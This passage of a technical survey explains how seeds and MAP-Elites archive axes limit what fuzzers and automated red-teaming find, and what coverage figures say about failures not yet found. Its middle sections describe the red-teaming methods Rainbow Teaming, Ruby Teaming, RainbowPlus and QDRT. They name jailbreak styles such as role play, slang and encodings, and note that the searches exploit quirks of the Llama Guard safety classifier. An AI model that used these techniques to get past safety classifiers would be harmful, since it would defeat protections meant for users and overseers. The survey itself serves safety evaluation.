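YARPGen and LegoFuzz mainly target optimisation faults, so a crash count is a poor measure of them. The comparison with MetaMut and Mut4All is more useful, because GCC's test suite includes every bug-triggering program from which FeatureFuzz took its features, so all three tools had the same old bugs to draw on. FeatureFuzz found 131 crashes that no other tool found, while MetaMut found 38 such crashes and SFT found 23. The results of a search therefore depend on how it uses its seeds as well as on what they contain.

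Combining features was essential. In a smaller comparison, with three runs per compiler, programs built from a single feature produced 51 distinct crashes and the full system produced 129. The linking model's contribution is less clear. Random combinations without that model or coverage feedback produced 127 crashes in one set of results, but 74 in another that reports the same average coverage. Random combinations of old features account for nearly all of the crashes if the first figure is right, whereas the model and the feedback together contributed a great deal if the second is right.

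The researchers ran FeatureFuzz for three days on newer versions of the compilers and reported 122 bugs, 106 of which developers confirmed as new. Of the reported bugs, 62 were in LLVM, even though every original feature came from a GCC bug. The two compilers evidently share some weaknesses, as HiCOND's results had also suggested, so a corpus of one program's failures can help test another.

Whether these bugs belong to new failure classes depends on how broadly one defines a cause. Most were separate faults unknown to the compilers' developers, so under a narrow definition each is its own class. But they are of familiar kinds: use of memory after the compiler has freed it, failed internal checks, and infinite recursion. FeatureFuzz could hardly have found other kinds, because its oracle detects only compiler crashes, not miscompilations.

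He et al. acknowledge that sampling from a fixed pool would leave the search "confined to previously observed bug patterns". To address this, their linking model can add features that are not in the pool. One crash in GCC 15 depended mainly on two added features, which together made a method call itself endlessly through its parent class.

The coverage figures only partly support the remedy. Over three runs, FeatureFuzz reached 31,663 lines of GCC that random combinations of old features missed. But two batches of random runs each reached 13,000 to 14,000 lines that the other missed, so chance could account for a good part of that figure. In LLVM, FeatureFuzz reached about 7,800 lines that the random combinations missed, but missed about 7,900 that they reached. The added features seem to have extended the search more in GCC, whose bugs supplied the training data, than in LLVM.

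### Seeds in tests of language models

Searches for failures in language models also depend on their starting examples. Amazon's loop for testing its Nova models carries forward only the prompts that caused a failure, whereas a fuzzer also keeps harmless intermediate inputs that reach new code. If none of the supplied prompts comes close to a certain kind of failure, the loop has little to build on to find it.

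The seeds can also influence what a search tests next. CART, Microsoft Research's red-teaming framework, looks up a related seed before each prompt and favours categories that have already produced failures. Suppose the target model is equally weak in two categories, but one has much better seeds. After ten tests in each, the well-seeded category might have five failures and the other one. Under CART's selection rule, the well-seeded category would then get the higher random draw about 97% of the time, so it would receive most of the later tests.

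The results would make the target look much weaker in one category than in the other, even though the difference came from the seeds. More rounds would not correct this quickly, because most of them would go to the category already ahead. Testers could check for this by running the same search on the same model from several different seed banks, with enough repetitions to rule out chance, as Herrera and colleagues did with files.

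## How archive axes decide which failures are kept

MAP-Elites keeps only the best solution in each cell of its archive, so it can find a failure and then discard it for a higher-scoring one in the same cell. The designer's choice of descriptors determines which failures share a cell.

### MAP-Elites step by step

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015. The designer supplies a descriptor function *d*(*x*) that returns the features of a solution *x*, a fitness function *f*(*x*) that scores how good *x* is, and a mutation function *m*(*x*) that turns *x* into a new solution. The designer also divides each feature into categories or ranges, and each combination across features is one cell of the archive. Two features with ten categories each give 100 cells.

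The algorithm, as Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), set it out, runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty grid, generate some random solutions, and put each in the cell that its descriptor gives.
2. Pick a stored solution *x* at random and mutate it to make *x*′ = *m*(*x*).
3. Work out the fitness *f*(*x*′) and the descriptor *d*(*x*′).
4. If the cell for *d*(*x*′) is empty, store *x*′ there. If it already holds a solution *y*, replace *y* with *x*′ only if *f*(*x*′) > *f*(*y*). Otherwise, discard *x*′.
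5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Solutions compete only within their own cell, so a mediocre solution can survive in a cell that few others reach, while a much better one is displaced from a crowded cell. Since the search builds every new solution from a stored one, the axes also affect what it tries next.

*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same replacement rule to evolve maths problems for training a language model. Its axis is the problem's setting, such as economic or recreational. The fitness is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving the problem, so it is highest for problems the model solves half the time. Two problems about a day at the beach would compete for one place even if one tested fractions and the other geometry.

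### Two failures in one cell

Suppose a tester builds a 2×2 archive for the calculator. One axis is whether an input has more than 20 characters, and the other is whether it contains brackets. The fitness is 1 if the calculator crashes and 0 if it doesn't. This calculator has three faults: it crashes on division by zero, on sums with more than nine digits, and on 40 or more nested brackets. The search produces five inputs in this order:

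| Input | Cell | Fitness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7+2 | Short, no brackets | 0 | Fills the empty cell |
| 1/0 | Short, no brackets | 1 | Replaces 7+2 |
| 999999998+2 | Short, no brackets | 1 | Discarded, because 1 is not greater than 1 |
| (7) | Short, brackets | 0 | Fills the empty cell |
| 7 inside 40 pairs of brackets | Long, brackets | 1 | Fills the empty cell |

The archive then looks like this:

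| | No brackets | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 characters | 1/0 | (7) |
| More than 20 characters | Empty | 7 inside 40 pairs of brackets |

The generator triggered all three faults and the oracle detected all three crashes, but the archive shows only two. More running time would not bring the third back, because no input can score higher than 1 and so nothing can displace 1/0. If the ten-digit sum had come first, the archive would have kept that and lost the division by zero. A finer fitness score would change which crash survives, but there would still be only one. (The tester could log every crash separately, but somebody would then have to sort the log.)

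If the second axis recorded division signs instead of brackets, the three crashes would fall into three different cells. But a tester who thinks of that axis probably already suspects division and could test it directly. Dividing the length axis more finely would also separate 1/0 (three characters) from 999999998+2 (eleven), but only by luck, since length has nothing to do with either fault.

### The hundred cells of Rainbow Teaming

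Rainbow Teaming uses MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Samvelyan and colleagues took direct inspiration from MADRID, an earlier search for weaknesses in systems of several trained agents. One axis of the Rainbow Teaming archive has ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and the other has ten attack styles, such as slang, role play and historical scenarios.

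In each round, the program picks a stored prompt as the parent and then a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model called the Mutator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style. For the second rewrite, it works from examples that the researchers wrote by hand for each style. People therefore chose both the name of each style and the examples that define it for the Mutator.

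If the new prompt is too similar to its parent, the program drops it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a Judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

The Judge's comparison takes the place of *f*(*x*) in the replacement rule. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a numerical score, the probability of "unsafe" that the safety classifier Llama Guard assigned. The scores soon reached their maximum of 1, after which the archive changed little, much as nothing could displace 1/0 from the calculator's grid. The resulting prompts did better than the standard version's when Llama Guard evaluated them, but worse when GPT-4 did. This suggests that the search exploited quirks of the classifier.

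After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 archived prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B. The figure for Llama 3-Instruct 8B was about the same. These rates cover only prompts that had already been selected for their cells, so they don't measure how often an attempt succeeded. At the batch size of 32 listed for these experiments, a run generates 64,000 candidate prompts. The similarity filter removes about a quarter of them, the target model answers the remaining 49,000 or slightly fewer, and the archive keeps at most 100.

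Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler versions on Llama 2-chat 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch. The other used the archive but mutated each prompt only within its own cell. The full method had a higher success rate than either, so building on earlier prompts and carrying them from one category to another both helped.

The paper shows those results only as curves, but it gives numbers for a similar comparison on trivia questions, where a failure is a wrong answer. With stepping stones, the search filled 97% of the cells and reached an average fitness of 0.91. Without them, it filled 90% and reached 0.79, and the cells it left empty were mostly those for short questions.

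An archive may also contain far fewer failure classes than filled cells, because the risk categories overlap and a prompt that works in one cell may work in another after a small change. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of how much wording the prompts share rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had filled many cells with versions of the same effective prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues note that this can help find a weakness unrelated to any category.

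A filled cell gives little evidence of how the target would handle other requests that fit the same label. The fraud category covers many possible requests, and the search can fill it with whichever one the target handles worst. In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues fixed the requests in advance, using 100 harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark and ten prompts for each. Llama Guard judged 66 of the 1,000 prompts successful, covering 41 behaviours. JailbreakBench's classifier judged only eight successful, covering seven behaviours.

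The choice of requests cannot explain the whole gap between 92% and 7%, because the set-ups differ in other ways too. Still, Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce a prompt for one specific behaviour.

### Labels chosen before the prompt exists

Standard MAP-Elites makes a solution and then measures its descriptor. Rainbow Teaming picks the descriptor first, uses the Mutator to write a prompt to match, and files that prompt under the requested label without checking that the label fits.

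Samvelyan and colleagues had good reasons for choosing the archive cell before generating a prompt to fill it. A classifier that labelled prompts afterwards would make mistakes, and a Mutator with no assigned cell might miss whole categories. Choosing the cell first also lets the program focus on the weak parts of the archive.

But a prompt may not match its label. Suppose the program requests a fraud prompt in slang, and the Mutator writes one that makes the target reveal part of another user's conversation. None of the ten risk categories covers this. The Judge's instructions are to pick the more harmful answer, whatever the topic. If it picks the new answer, the new prompt replaces the one in the cell and can become a parent. But the archive still labels it "fraud, slang", so somebody would have to read the answer to notice the new kind of failure. If the Judge finds the new answer less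 harmful, the program discards the prompt, even though nothing else in the archive resembles it.

The final evaluation could also miss such a failure. Llama Guard counts an attack as successful only if the answer violates the risk category assigned to the prompt, so it would count an unlisted failure as an unsuccessful attack. GPT-4 does not use the assigned category, but it is instructed to look for the same ten categories.

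Llama Guard's results suggest that few of the surviving prompts drifted between risk categories. It classified 95% of those in the Llama 2-chat 7B archives as successful, which means that nearly all the answers matched their assigned risk according to the classifier. The classification did not cover whether the prompts matched their assigned style.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran Rainbow Teaming with 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, then had judge models label the results. By these labels, its prompts covered on average 40%, 66% and 46% of the 154 combinations of category and style on three target models.

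Drift may account for some of the empty cells, but it is unclear how many, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many cells the requested labels would have filled. Their judge also had to choose exactly one style for each prompt. If the Mutator rewrites a role-play prompt in slang and keeps the role play, both labels are reasonable, but the judge may choose role play and leave the slang cell empty.

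Labelling prompts after they are generated doesn't identify new styles either. The judge has to answer with one of the eleven style numbers, so it would put a prompt in an unlisted style under whichever listed style seemed closest.

Some gaps in a set of axes are easier to see. For its trivia questions, Rainbow Teaming used an axis with four question words: who, what, when and where. The program therefore never requested a question beginning with "why" or "how", and even a full archive would not show how the target handles them. The ten attack styles did not include a plain, undisguised request. Wang and colleagues added one, bringing their list to eleven.

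### The study that filled 36 of 216 cells

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) describes a small experiment in which people chose the archive's axes and nearly every part of the attack. The search combines one of six strategies, such as role play or an appeal to authority, with one of six ways of encoding the text, one of which leaves it unchanged. It may add a second strategy and a persona, and a program then assembles the prompt from templates. The archive's three axes are strategy, encoding and length, each with six categories, which gives 216 cells.

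Mitra tested four models for at most 30 generations of 30 prompts each, so each model received no more than about 900 prompts. Every prompt contained the same placeholder request. The oracle searched each answer for refusal phrases. Mitra checked 50 answers by hand and estimated that the oracle misclassified about 12%, mostly by counting evasive answers as refusals.

The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, and the number of filled cells levelled off near generation 20. Either the search had found nearly all the failures, or it had used up the prompts it could readily make from its parts. Mitra did not run an experiment to separate these explanations, but the evidence favours the second.

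The main reason is the replacement rule. An empty cell accepts any prompt, including one that the target refuses, so the number of filled cells measures the variety of prompts written and not the number of failures found. A search against a model that refused everything could fill just as many cells. In fact, one of the four models complied under every strategy and another never complied, yet Mitra reports that the number of filled cells levelled off at about the same point for both. (The compliant model's run ended at generation 20, so it is weak evidence of a plateau.)

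The templates probably also make many cells unreachable, because with one fixed request, a given strategy and encoding may produce prompts of only one or two of the six lengths. Some of the 36 pairs of strategy and encoding probably appeared at several lengths and others not at all. If each pair had filled exactly one of the 36 filled cells, each strategy would appear in a sixth of them, but Mitra found that the most common strategy appeared in 31% and the least common in 9%. The search may therefore not have exhausted even the combinations its templates allow.

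Mitra attributes the plateau to a budget large enough for such a compact space, and expects that a larger vocabulary would need a larger budget. This is consistent with the vocabulary having limited the search. A simple test would be to add a seventh encoding or a second request after generation 20 and continue the search. If new failures appeared, the plateau would have come from the vocabulary.

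Even then, the search could not find failures that depend on the target's own earlier answers. One of the six strategies imitates a conversation of several turns, but the program sends the whole conversation to the target as a single message.

### Remembering, keeping more, and measuring

Later systems changed several parts of Rainbow Teaming but kept its two axes. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gave each cell a memory of its last three successful prompts, with comments from another model on how well each one worked. The Mutator receives these when it writes the next prompt for that cell. A prompt that loses its place in the cell can therefore still influence the search until newer successes push it out of the memory.

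On Llama 2-chat 7B, Ruby Teaming's archive reached a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for Toh and colleagues' own version of Rainbow Teaming. Its successes were also spread more evenly over the risk categories, scoring 0.95 compared with 0.89 on an index where 1 means perfectly even. A longer memory did not improve the success rate, which after 1,000 iterations was 65% with three stored prompts and 49% with four.

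Toh and colleagues could not reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results exactly, which they attribute mainly to using a Mutator a tenth the size of the original. Tests of the same target with nearly the same axes gave success rates of 92% in one laboratory and 54% in another, though the evaluators also differed. An archive's success rate depends heavily on the model that writes the prompts, so a low rate may reflect a weak Mutator rather than a safe target.

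Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) argue in *RainbowPlus* that keeping only one prompt per cell, and overwriting earlier finds, loses material the search could have built on and may make it settle too early on one approach within each cell. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold. With Ministral-8B as the target, it collected an average of 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

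Most of that hundredfold gain follows from the design, because an archive with 100 places can hold at most 100 prompts. For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues also took only the best prompt from each RainbowPlus cell. With one set of seeds, 95.55% of these prompts succeeded against Ministral-8B, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming.

Part of this gain may come from the scoring. RainbowPlus scores prompts with a small version of Llama Guard instead of the Judge's comparisons, then uses a larger version to count successes. Samvelyan and colleagues had found that scoring with Llama Guard raised measured success when Llama Guard was the evaluator and lowered it when GPT-4 was.

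Dang and colleagues report that the two methods' prompts were about equally varied in wording, but they measured this on one prompt per cell because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computation. So the result doesn't show whether the 10,418 prompts contain many more kinds of failure than the 100, or many more versions of the same kinds. RainbowPlus would have kept both crashes in the calculator's crowded cell but would not have shown that they had different causes.

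Wang and colleagues' system, QDRT, trains four small language models to write attacks, each specialising in some of the attack styles. The training reward for a prompt is the product of three numbers from judge models: the probability that the answer falls in the requested risk category, the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and a score for harm. Each cell holds many prompts, and the program files each prompt by its measured label, so a prompt that drifts from one listed category to another still ends up in the right cell.

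QDRT outperformed the best earlier method for training attackers by a relative average of 27.63% in coverage and 25.97% in QD-Score, which is the sum of the harm scores over all cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, coverage rose from 74% to 96% of the cells. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, QDRT still led, but its QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10%, so part of each score depended on which model labelled the styles.

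The same reward discourages the system from leaving its categories. Suppose two prompts both score 0.9 for harm and 0.9 for style. The one whose answer fits the requested risk category with probability 0.9 gets a reward of 0.73, while the one whose answer fits with probability 0.1 gets only 0.08, although the harm is just as great. Training then makes prompts like the second less common. An attacker that follows its instructions more closely fills the grid better, but it is less likely to find, by chance, a failure outside the grid's categories.

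| Method | Categories people chose | Prompts kept per cell | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 10 risks, 10 styles | 1 | Requested in advance |
| Ruby Teaming | 11 risks, the same 10 styles | 1, plus a memory of 3 | Requested in advance |
| RainbowPlus | Risks and styles, 100 cells in all | All above a threshold | Requested in advance |
| QDRT | 14 risks, 11 styles | Many | Measured by judge models |

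The risk categories mostly come from lists written for safety classifiers, and the styles mostly come from Rainbow Teaming's original ten. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that later work could discover categories automatically. Wang and colleagues leave open how much their results depend on the choice of categories.

### What axes add to a search

Axes have these limits, but without them, a search rewarded only for causing harm tends to repeat whatever works. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker in roughly this way, and its prompts covered between 58% and 68% of the cells on three target models, compared with 96% to 98% for QDRT. The comparison favours QDRT because it uses the same categories that QDRT was trained to cover. Sorting both sets of prompts by categories that neither system had used would be a better test. Even so, the first attacker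 missed dozens of cells that people considered worth testing.

An axis can also lead the search to a failure that the axis doesn't describe. Neither axis in the calculator's grid is defined by recursion or memory, but a program that requests inputs to fill empty cells would ask for long inputs with brackets, and one way to write those is to nest the brackets deeply. Length is a useful axis because the designer can choose it without a theory of what will go wrong, and it pushes the search towards inputs it might otherwise never try.

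Rainbow Teaming provides some evidence that cells contain more failures than their labels or current occupants suggest. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they repeated the search on the retrained model with the same categories, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The hundred cells still contained failures that the first 15 archives had not shown. It is unclear whether these were new classes of failure or new versions of old ones, because nobody sorted them by cause.

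DéjàQ is a clearer example of an archive admitting something that its axes don't describe. Its only axis is the setting of a maths problem, but some of its mutations change the mathematics. These sometimes produce problems that are impossible or have the wrong answer. Röpke and colleagues evolved an archive for 100 rounds with an untrained copy of the model and had another model check the results. About 22% of the problems were invalid when the mutations changed only the setting, and about 44% when they could also change the mathematics. The invalid problems had ordinary labels such as "economic", and the grid looked the same with or without them.

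## What coverage figures and clean runs say about failures not found

An archive records the failures that a search found and kept. Anyone who relies on the tested system also wants to know how likely it is to fail in some other way. Testers usually answer with either the number of tests that passed or the share of the program or archive that the search covered.

### The bound from a clean run

If each of *n* independent random inputs has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million tests without a failure, the upper bound is about three in a million.

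A clean run bounds the failure rate among the generator's inputs, which may differ greatly from the rate in use. For example, suppose a calculator crashes on division by zero and on 40 nested brackets, and the grammar used to test it has no division rule and opens a bracket half the time. A billion random inputs would very probably all pass, giving a bound of three failures per billion inputs. That bound is correct for the generator's inputs, because the bracket fault turns up about once in 1.1 trillion of them and the division fault never does. But if one in a thousand of users' calculations divides by zero, their crash rate will be more than 300,000 times the bound.

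The bound also no longer applies if the generator's probabilities change. If the generator opens a bracket nine times in ten, about one input in 68 crashes the same calculator. Similarly, LLVM handled a million Csmith programs without a fault one night in 2019. That run put an upper bound on how often a default Csmith program would expose a bug, but not on how often programs from other generators would.

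### Behaviours seen exactly once

Even a clean run contains information about what the search has yet to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this with a method from ecology. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest never catch every species, so they estimate how many they have missed from how many they have caught only once or twice. *STADS* treats each test input as an insect and each distinct program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species.

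The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate. If *f*₁ behaviours have appeared exactly once in *n* inputs, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about *f*₁/*n*. To see why, suppose that each input shows one behaviour. Then *f*₁ of the *n* inputs show a behaviour that none of the other *n* − 1 inputs show. The next input is compared with *n* inputs instead of *n* − 1, so the chance that its behaviour is missing from them is almost the same.

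If 20 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in 10 million inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 20/10,000,000, or two in a million. At that rate, a tester can expect to wait about 500,000 inputs for the next new behaviour, or about eight minutes at a thousand inputs a second.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, if none has appeared so far. The bound holds only if the tool registers the failure as a new behaviour. If a calculator returns a wrong answer on a familiar path, a count of paths and crashes will miss it. The 3/*n* rule also gives a tighter bound on failures here, three in 10 million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful as a measure of how much the search is still discovering.

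Böhme ran AFL for a week on the JPEG reader djpeg and compared the state of the search after 12 and 24 hours:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input shows a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
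| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

AFL normally displays the number of paths found and the time since the last new one, but no estimate of how many remain. Based on the time since the last new path, stopping would have seemed reasonable after 12 hours, and continuing after 24. The Good–Turing estimate instead favored continuing after 12 hours and stopping after 24. Later results supported the estimate, since AFL found only about 300 more paths in the remaining six days.

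Böhme also estimated how many paths AFL could find in total. The formula adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, so the estimated total was about 6,370 and the search was 78% complete. After 24 hours the search appeared to be 98% complete, which implies a total of about 5,200. But by the end of the week AFL had already exceeded that total, with 5,392 paths found, and the estimate had risen to 5,408. By that estimate, the search had been about 94% complete after 24 hours.

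A footnote in *STADS* restricts all these estimates to inputs that AFL can generate from the available seeds and mutation operators: "All statistical claims will hold only over AFL's search space." The 5,408 paths are therefore a total for one fuzzer and one set of seeds. If a search tested a calculator using a grammar with no division rule, it would soon have repeatedly triggered most of the behaviours it could reach. Its estimated chance of a discovery would approach zero and its estimated completeness would approach 100%, even though it had never tested division.

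### Estimates that run too high or too low

The argument for Good–Turing assumed that each input shows one behaviour. If the tester counts pieces of code instead of paths, a single input can show hundreds of new ones. In a hypothetical example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth input is the first to enter a long, rarely used part of a program, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that number by the 100 inputs gives a Good–Turing estimate of 10.21, which cannot be a probability.

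Lee and Böhme count inputs instead of pieces of code. Only three of the hundred inputs ran any code that no other input ran, so they estimate a 3/100 chance that the next input will reach new code. In a 24-hour run on Freetype2, a library for displaying fonts, 425 pieces of code were each run by only one input, but just 59 inputs accounted for all of them. Lee and Böhme then doubled the number of inputs, and 58 of the additional ones reached new code. That was almost exactly the number expected from counting inputs, while the estimate from counting pieces of code was about seven times too high.

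Even a good estimate of the chance of reaching new code can be far above the chance of finding a new bug, because most newly reached code doesn't expose one. On four programs with bugs that random testing could find within a day, the average error was 38 to 348 times the actual chance of finding a new bug for the grouped estimate, and 124 to 3,557 times for the ordinary estimate.

Those tests ran without coverage feedback, so every input came from the same distribution. With feedback on, the distribution changes during the search. In Böhme's djpeg run, AFL had covered 83.3% of the program's statements by minute 15, compared with the 71.7% predicted from the statistics at minute 10. Böhme attributes the difference to the changing distribution.

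Adaptation can also make a search look closer to completion than it is. When AFL saves an input that shows a new behaviour, many altered copies of it repeat that behaviour, which then no longer counts as seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which is based on behaviours seen only once, can therefore fall. The same copies may also bring further behaviours within reach, so the real chance of a discovery can hold steady or rise while the estimate falls. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) warn in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a search may need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk that the uncorrected estimate suggests it has already reached.

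Researchers have proposed several corrections. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs, with coverage feedback switched on:

| Estimate | How it deals with adaptation | Average error across programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Counts behaviours seen once since the search last saved an input | Too low by a factor of about 2,600 |
| Mean Local | Makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by the chance of choosing that seed | Too high by a factor of about 70 |
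| Mean Local, grouped | Does the same, but counts new code from one input only once | Too high by a factor of about 33 |

The averages are on a logarithmic scale and hide large differences between programs. The grouped version's estimate was too high by a factor of about 2 for the database program SQLite and about 600 for the compression library zlib. Lee and Böhme blame some of the worst errors on newly saved inputs, which get a high default estimate until the search has altered them.

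A tester who wants to avoid stopping too early should prefer an overestimate to an underestimate. But these errors are so large that a figure such as "one in a million" from an adaptive search is at best a rough indication.

### The rising price of each new bug

A tester who finds the estimated risk too high can add machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how many more bugs this finds. They ran AFL and LibFuzzer, a Google fuzzer that tests individual parts of a program, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years. Each time the number of machines doubled, the searches found roughly the same number of additional bugs within a fixed time. A linear increase in the number of bugs found therefore requires exponentially more machines.

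Suppose a company's 25,000 machines no longer find anything in a month, but 2.5 million machines find five critical bugs in the same time. After the company fixes those five, the law predicts that an attacker with 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, would find at most five more in a month.

A simple model accounts for the pattern. If bug *i* has probability *pᵢ* of appearing on each input, the expected number of bugs found after *n* independent inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n* over all the bugs. Suppose a program's most frequent bug appears once in a thousand inputs, and each of its other bugs is ten times rarer than the last. A million inputs will almost certainly find the first three bugs and have a 63% chance of finding the fourth. Each further tenfold increase in inputs will find about one more bug.

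Böhme and Falk simulated searches on thousands of machines by dividing the time stamps of ordinary runs by the number of machines, assuming that machines share their finds instantly and without overhead. Their other main result, that twice the machines find the same bugs in half the time, follows almost directly from this assumption. The result that finding more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines is better supported, because it depends on how discoveries slowed down in real runs. Real machines would also lose some time to coordination, so even more of them would be needed to find new bugs.

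The law describes past runs, and the trend can change. When AFL ran for three months on the XML library libxml2, coverage grew along one line on the logarithmic scale, rose suddenly, and then grew along a second line. A forecast from the first phase would have missed that rise. The choice of seeds also affects the trend. Böhme and Falk noticed that searches starting from the seeds supplied with OSS-Fuzz projects often soon stopped finding new features, so they removed those seeds to have growth to measure.

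Coverage growth slows in much the same way. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly logarithmically, and another study in which fuzzers that covered more code also found more bugs. Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to a search's overall progress, but it is weak evidence about whether the search has found any particular bug. For example, OSS-Fuzz had covered the faulty part of libwebp extensively for years without finding the flaw.

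### Three kinds of archive coverage

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) work out what an archive's coverage figures can guarantee. A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning, and developers use the scores to choose between the language model's answers or to train it. Shihab and Afrin searched for edits that made the final answer of a correct maths solution wrong but raised the solution's score. The severity of such a failure is the size of the rise, on a scale from 0 to 1.

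Their search used MAP-Elites with five kinds of edit and five sizes, making 25 cells. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- *Visitation coverage* is the share of cells in which the search tried at least one valid edit.
- *Exploit coverage* is the share in which it found an edit that made the answer wrong and raised the score.
- *Robustness coverage* is the share in which, after a repair, somebody has established an upper limit on the severity of every remaining failure.

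Mitra's figure of 36 filled cells out of 216 measures visitation coverage, because a prompt could fill an empty cell even if the target refused it. The success rate of a Rainbow Teaming archive is closer to exploit coverage. Neither measures robustness coverage, because a cell may contain a worse failure than any the search found there.

Exploit coverage also doesn't measure how severe failures are. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with each solution scored by the average of its steps, the search found failures in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest rise in score was 0.294. On a second model, from the RLHFlow project, it found failures in every cell (100% exploit coverage), but the largest rise was only 0.005.

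The test reported no failures for a third model because the program that read the scores failed to interpret the model's output and returned zero every time. Shihab and Afrin noticed this and excluded the result, which would otherwise have looked like perfect robustness.

### Why 96% coverage can leave a severe failure

Suppose a repair reduces severity to at most ε in a share ρ of the cells, and severity in every other cell is at most *B*, counting any harm the repair causes. Then the average severity over all cells is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)*B*, and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have severity above ε.

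If 96 of 100 cells have a severity of 0.02 and the other four could be as high as 1, the average severity is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.06, but the worst cell could still have a severity of 1. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on the covered share alone can guarantee a lower worst case, because the most severe cell may always be uncovered. The average can also mislead because it weights every cell equally, regardless of how often its failures would arise in use.

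A simulated archive of 576 cells, whose severities were known in advance, illustrates this. A few regions were severe and most were mild. MAP-Elites explored the archive, and a simulated repair then lowered the severity to 0.017 in every cell the search had reached.

| Edits tried | Cells covered | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
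| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 edits, the search covered about 150 more cells without reaching the worst remaining one. At 99.8% coverage, the one cell left had a severity about nine times that of the repaired cells. The exact figures depend on the artificial landscape and on a repair that always works, so they illustrate the theorem but don't predict how a real model would behave.

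Repairing the Qwen model similarly made failures less common but did less to reduce the worst one. The search found failures on 8 of 54 test problems before the repair and on two to four afterwards, depending on the training run. The worst rise fell only from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Training on random attacks worked at least as well as training on the archive, so Shihab and Afrin credit the training itself rather than the archive's variety.

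### What a worst-case guarantee requires

To bound the worst failure, a tester needs to know how far any possible attack can be from the nearest one already checked. Shihab and Afrin's theorem assumes a measure of distance between attacks that covers both the original problem and the meaning of the edit. It also assumes that every possible attack lies within some distance *r* of a checked one, and that severity changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If every checked attack has severity at most ε after the repair, no possible attack can have severity above ε + *Lr*.

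If ε is 0.02, *L* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, the worst case is 0.12. Halving *r* lowers it to 0.07, so checking more attacks helps if the new ones fill gaps between the old ones. Checking many more attacks close to the old ones doesn't change *r*, so the guarantee stays the same.

These demands are hard to meet for text. Two edits of the same kind and size can differ greatly in meaning, so the distance between cells is a poor measure of the distance between attacks. Shihab and Afrin illustrate the formula with numbers from the Qwen experiment. The result stayed at 0.48 when they counted between 5 and 20 cells as checked, and fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25. They do not present either figure as a guarantee, because they estimated *L* from the attacks they had seen and treated each cell as a single point.

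The theorem also requires a definition of every possible attack, which a grid cannot provide. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that "entirely new operator families may lie outside the descriptor grid". All the failures they used for the repair came from one kind of edit, so they could not measure whether the repair protected the model against other kinds. A sixth kind of edit would have no row in the grid, and covering all 25 cells would not bound its severity.

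### When to stop and when to change the generator

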